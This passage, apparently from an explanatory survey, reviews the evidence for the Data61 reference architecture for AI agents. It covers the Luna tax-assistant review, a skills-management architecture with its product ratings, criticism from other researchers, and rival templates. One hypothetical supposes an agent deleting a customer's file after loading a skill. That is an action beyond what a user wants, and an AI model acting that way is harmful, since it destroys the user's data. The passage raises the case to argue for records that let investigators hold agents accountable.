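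The assumption that the parts have already been shown to work is weakest for the responsible-AI plugins. Lu and colleagues cite only their group's own earlier work for the risk assessor, the recorder and both registries. The comparison leaves out the risk assessor and both registries, and the recorder has only a loose match in one agent. The comparison is better evidence for the ordinary parts, such as memory and planning.

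The comparison is also a limited test of completeness. It covers only two agents, MetaGPT and HuggingGPT, from a varied field. Its rows are the template's own components, so any part of either agent that had no place in the template would not have appeared. A stricter test would list all of each agent's parts first, then try to place them in the template without interpreting the definitions as loosely as in the guardrail match.

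There is even less evidence that the template is usable. Both agents existed before the group published the template, so it did not help their designers. Galster and Avgeriou judge a template's utility by whether an organisation can turn it into a meaningful architecture of its own. For a template drawn from existing systems, they advise evaluators to concentrate on how efficiently designers can do this. The group instead worked from finished agents back to the template.

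A mapping also cannot show that a part makes an agent safer. That requires comparing the agent with and without the part, and the MetaGPT paper includes a simple comparison of this kind. Hong and colleagues added a loop in which the engineer agent runs its code, reads the errors and tries again up to three times. The average number of corrections that people had to make fell from 2.25 to 0.83. This is some evidence that the feedback loop, which the mapping labels self-reflection, helps. Lu and colleagues ran no such comparison for the guardrails or any other plugin.

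Other evaluators have found gaps by asking future users what a system would need to do. In *Towards a Method for the Evaluation of Reference Architectures*, Angelov, Trienekens and Grefen describe testing a template for software that handles business contracts. Three researchers worked through example situations and found that the template needed an extra component. Then 25 contract managers, executives and other professionals suggested situations. To the researchers' surprise, the template did not properly handle the highest-ranked one, so they added another component. The evaluation took about three months, and Angelov and colleagues still expected to learn more about the template's quality once people used it to design real systems.

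## How has the architecture been used, tested and criticised?

Most documented use of the templates comes from the Data61 group, which has filled in parts of the agent template, used it to review a commercial product, and written a further architecture for agent skills. Researchers elsewhere have cited the template, compared their own designs with it and, in one case, criticised it in detail, but none reports building an agent from it.

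Three early follow-ups added detail to the architecture. The *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, which Liu, Lo, Lu and colleagues published in the *Journal of Systems and Software* in 2025, describes 18 patterns with their benefits and drawbacks. A decision model from August 2024, which Xing co-wrote, helps designers choose between the template's options. A paper by Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues from the same month describes the guardrails layer by layer.

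### The review of Luna

In *AgentArcEval*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a method for reviewing the architecture of agents and try it on Luna, a commercial assistant that answers Australian tax professionals' questions, with references to the Australian Taxation Office's legal database. Luna ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Xing is not one of the paper's nine authors, two of whom work for Luna's maker, Empathetic AI.

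The method adapts the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, which Rick Kazman, a co-author, published with two colleagues in 2000. Reviewers write short scenarios that describe an event, how the system should respond and how they would measure the response. They then check whether the design can deliver that response. The group argues that agents need their own version because an agent chooses its subtasks and tools while it runs, so nobody can fully specify its structure in advance. Designers can still set limits, such as a cap on computing costs, which the guardrails enforce. The group therefore calls guardrail design "the principal architectural control point".

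The group wrote general scenarios for eleven quality attributes. The reviewers worked with Luna's architects, developers and product managers to pick the seven that mattered most for a tax assistant, leaving out security, fairness, availability and safety. The reviewers also took requirements from Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard, such as keeping records so that others can check an organisation's compliance. This use of the standard is not evidence that the government uses the template.

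| Quality attribute | Target | Main changes decided on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% accuracy in giving relevant answers, and 95% correct references | Store each question in a tax ruling separately, re-rank search results, and keep user profiles |
| Adaptability | 99% of valid feedback leads to a correct update | Add a memory for users' feedback |
| Efficiency | Under one second for a question answered before | Reuse the earlier answer after checking that the law has not changed |
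| Transparency | 95% of users understand the explanation | List every legal source and the model version |
| Observability | Log every question, answer and piece of feedback | Add a logging layer across all components |
| Contestability | Resolve every challenge to an answer within 48 hours | Track in memory how each challenge is resolved |
| Privacy | Filter 99% of sensitive data | Put guardrails on all components |

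The percentages and times are targets. Lu and colleagues did not measure Luna before and after the changes, so the review does not show that Luna became more accurate or more private.

The privacy change shows the template's approach in practice most clearly. Luna's original design removed personal details only from the user's prompt, so it would miss any in retrieved documents or the model's own answers. The original design also had no support for observability. The new logging layer records every component's inputs and outputs, much like the run-time log in the system architecture.

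The reviewers rejected some ideas because of the expense or upkeep. Sending the model several versions of each question might have improved its understanding but would have meant paying for more calls. A knowledge graph, which stores facts and the links between them, would have captured the relations between tax rules better than the existing database, but the team would have had to update it every week as new rulings came in.

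The reviewers also matched Luna's parts to the agent template. Luna's context engine corresponds to the template's context engineering, its two databases to the knowledge base, and its search and answer-writing components to task execution. Both designs have planning, memory, guardrails and a logging layer, but the memory, logging layer and system-wide guardrails match partly because the reviewers had just added them to Luna's design. Luna's data-preparation modules, such as the crawler that collects tax rulings, have no explicit place in the template. The paper treats these modules as auxiliary, although several of the accuracy decisions concerned how Luna collects and stores rulings.

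This is still better evidence of usefulness than the mapping of MetaGPT and HuggingGPT, because a company's own staff took part and the review changed the design of a real product. It is harder to tell how much the template contributed, because anyone who asked whether Luna can log every answer would notice that it has no logging layer, even without a reference architecture.

### Agent skills and the missing evidence

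The group's largest follow-up is its 2026 architecture for managing the skill files that agents load. Xing is the third of its six authors, and Zhu, Lu and Xu also took part. Xia and colleagues reviewed 36 working systems and 51 academic papers, extracted 342 practices, and condensed them into ten patterns. They then arranged the work of managing skills in four layers:

- The supply chain layer stores skills, distributes them and accepts new versions.
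- Mediation decides which skills take part in a task and loads them.
- Execution control decides what the agent may do while it uses a skill, and enforces the decision.
- Evidence and feedback records what happened, checks whether the skill worked, and proposes improvements.

The authors rated eight products, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI, on nine responsibilities spread over these layers. In the first three layers, they found evidence that the product fulfilled the responsibility in 47 of 48 ratings. In the evidence and feedback layer, they found it in only 10 of 24, and nine of those ten depended on an optional workflow or a particular configuration. The other 14 were rated partial or missing.

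Suppose an agent deletes a customer's file after loading a skill. An investigator would want to know which version of the skill it loaded and what permitted the deletion. With the right settings, Claude Code and Codex can link a skill to permission decisions and tool results. But the event records that Xia and colleagues examined include the skill's name but not its version. If someone has edited the skill since, those records do not show which instructions the agent had.

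To fill this gap, the authors propose a "Runtime Skill-BOM", a record for each run that lists the skills involved, their versions, the permissions that applied and what the agent did. They build on the agent template's black box recorder and AI bill of materials, among other work, and say the new record combines both roles for skills. The complete record is a proposal that combines mechanisms existing systems provide only in part. The ratings suggest that in 2026 leading products still often lacked the kind of evidence the group asked for in 2023, though Xia and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

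This mapping was more careful than the one in the agent paper. The authors graded each function as realised, partial or not established, using written rules, and recorded a reason for every rating. They acknowledge several limits. The eight products came from the same review that produced the architecture, which makes a good fit more likely. The first author did the rating alone after a joint pilot. The ratings depend largely on public documentation, so a product may have functions that its company has not described. The authors chose the products for variety, so the proportions do not represent the market. Nearly all the academic papers were preprints, most of them from 2026. To go beyond documentation, the authors also applied the architecture to two open-source agents and found gaps in controls that the agents' documentation describes.

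### The objection that the template lacks a theory

In *Agentic Design Patterns*, Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026) criticise both the agent template and the pattern catalogue. They regard both works as collections of functions observed in existing agents, with no theory of why the parts interact as they do. They also object that the patterns are often high-level choices, such as which type of planner to use, rather than patterns in the classic sense set out by Gamma and colleagues in *Design Patterns* (1995). A classic pattern, such as the adapter, describes how particular parts work together to solve a recurring problem.

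The first complaint describes the group's method fairly. Generalising from existing agents is useful because their parts should already work, but parts that work separately can still interfere with each other. In the invoice example, the guardrail hid the account number that the payment tool needed. A designer is more likely to notice such a conflict in a description of what each part passes to the next than in a list of parts.

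The complaint fits the responsible-AI plugins less well. Existing agents offered little support for the recorder, the risk assessor and the two registries, so these parts seem to be based more on a view of what an accountable agent needs than on a count of what agents already had. They have a rationale, but the evidence for them is weaker than Dao and colleagues' description implies.

The second complaint is also only partly fair. Choosing between a passive and a proactive goal creator is a high-level decision, but the catalogue also has its own adapter pattern and a registry for finding tools and agents, both of which deal with how parts connect. Dao and colleagues concede some of this in a table comparing earlier work, where they credit the catalogue with specific patterns, a link to classic patterns, and support for system design.

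Their alternative starts from system theory. It divides an agent into five subsystems (reasoning, perception, action, learning and communication with other agents) and offers 12 patterns for problems within and between them. To demonstrate it, they analyse ReAct, a widely used design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. They point out that ReAct cannot check what it observes, and they propose a component that validates each observation before the model uses it, but they did not build the improved agent. They say the framework is mostly conceptual and still needs benchmarks, so there is no evidence yet that starting from theory produces better agents than starting from examples. The framework also offers less help with accountability than Data61's architecture, and they list accountability as an open problem. Their "Recorder" pattern saves the agent's state so it can be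 restored later, whereas Data61's recorder keeps evidence for investigators.

The Data61 group does not appear to have replied directly to the criticism, and Xia and colleagues do not discuss it. Their skills architecture still partly answers the first complaint, because it specifies how the parts depend on each other. For example, loading a skill can run commands in some products, so the architecture sends those commands through the same control as any other action. Otherwise they could run before anything had checked them. A revised skill must also pass an acceptance step before future tasks can use it. Xia and colleagues worked out these dependencies from documented practice and their own reasoning, without a general theory, and only for skills. The agent template does not give a similar account of how its plugins depend on each other.

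### Use by other researchers

Two summaries of the work for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute could be mistaken for outside reviews, but Lu wrote both.

*A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (October 2026) comes closest to an outside test. It sorts the parts of an architecture published by others under its own list of responsibilities. The borrowed architecture is almost certainly the Data61 agent template, since its parts include a black box recorder, a continuous risk assessor, an AIBOM, and "external, fine-tuned, or sovereign" models. The recorder, risk assessor and explainer all fall under one responsibility, accountability and operational evidence, while guardrails fall under three. The exercise tested the newer architecture rather than Data61's, but it does show that outsiders could interpret Data61's components and find a place for them.

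In *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents* (2026), Souza and Machado, of the Federal University of Campina Grande in Brazil, use the reference architecture as a starting point for evaluating agents. They cite it among the works that established the building blocks of agents, and their list of those blocks includes "interaction engineering" and "responsible AI mechanisms". They criticise such works for not connecting the components to behaviour that an evaluator can observe. If an agent fails a task, an evaluator cannot tell from its overall success rate whether the planner, the memory or the choice of tool was at fault. Souza and Machado plan to evaluate the same agents with both the usual overall scores and a measure for each component, and to compare how well each method identifies the part that failed. Their three-page paper is a proposal, with no results yet.

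A citation can also overstate the template's influence. In *TimeArch*, Waseem, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) present a prototype in which AI agents help people design software, and they list the Data61 template among works that provide "architectural foundations" for agents. Their prototype has audit logs, evaluator agents and points at which a human must approve the work, all of which would fit the template. But Waseem and colleagues attribute their method instead to an established design method from the Software Engineering Institute, an international standard for software quality, and Amazon's guidance for cloud systems.

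In *A Functional Software Reference Architecture for LLM-Integrated Systems*, Bucaioni, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) wrote that there was no commonly accepted reference architecture for software that integrates large language models. Their literature search found only three relevant studies, two of which were Data61's taxonomy and agent template. The claim is defensible if agents count as a separate class of system, and in any case a published template is not necessarily a commonly accepted one. But they also wrote that no documented reference architecture existed for such systems. This is hard to reconcile with Data61's system architecture, which they do not cite. They may have missed it because they searched for "software architecture" together with "large language model", while the Data61 group writes about "foundation models".

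Bucaioni and colleagues presented a rival template at the International Conference on Software Architecture in April 2025. It has four layers, with monitoring and guardrails running alongside them. When they mapped three open-source systems onto it, they found some form of monitoring in all three but a guardrail in only one. The Data61 group responded in *AgentArcEval* that the rival template covers many kinds of system, while its own is specific to agents and has guardrails built in at several levels.

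In July 2026 a team at Queen's University in Canada also started afresh. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) state that coding agents had no reference architecture, and they do not cite the Data61 work. They derived ten components from the documentation and source code of five coding agents, keeping only those they could find in all five. One is security, which covers permissions, user confirmations and, in some products, isolated environments for running code. None is a provenance registry, a risk assessor or an explainer. This agrees with Xia and colleagues' finding that products now commonly include controls on what an agent may do, but not components that would help someone account for its actions afterwards.

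The Queen's team then used its template to study how changes to an agent's components relate to changes in its performance. It ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, on 50 software-repair tasks, using the same model throughout. Large changes to the code that communicates with the model tended to go with lower success rates. Releases in which fixes made up more of the security changes tended to use fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The correlations were modest, at about 0.34 in magnitude, and the sample was small, so Ben Sghaier and colleagues' results help show where to look for problems more than they prove what causes them. The same approach could test whether a guardrail or a recorder changes how well an agent works.

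New templates continue to appear. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) sets out another layered architecture for agents, starting from research on intelligent agents that predates language models. Such variety is normal in a young field, but it leaves engineers without the shared names that a reference architecture is meant to provide. For example, the Data61 work assigns the recording of what a system did to a "black box recorder" or "AgentOps", Bucaioni's template assigns it largely to "monitoring", and the template from Queen's assigns it to "persistence".
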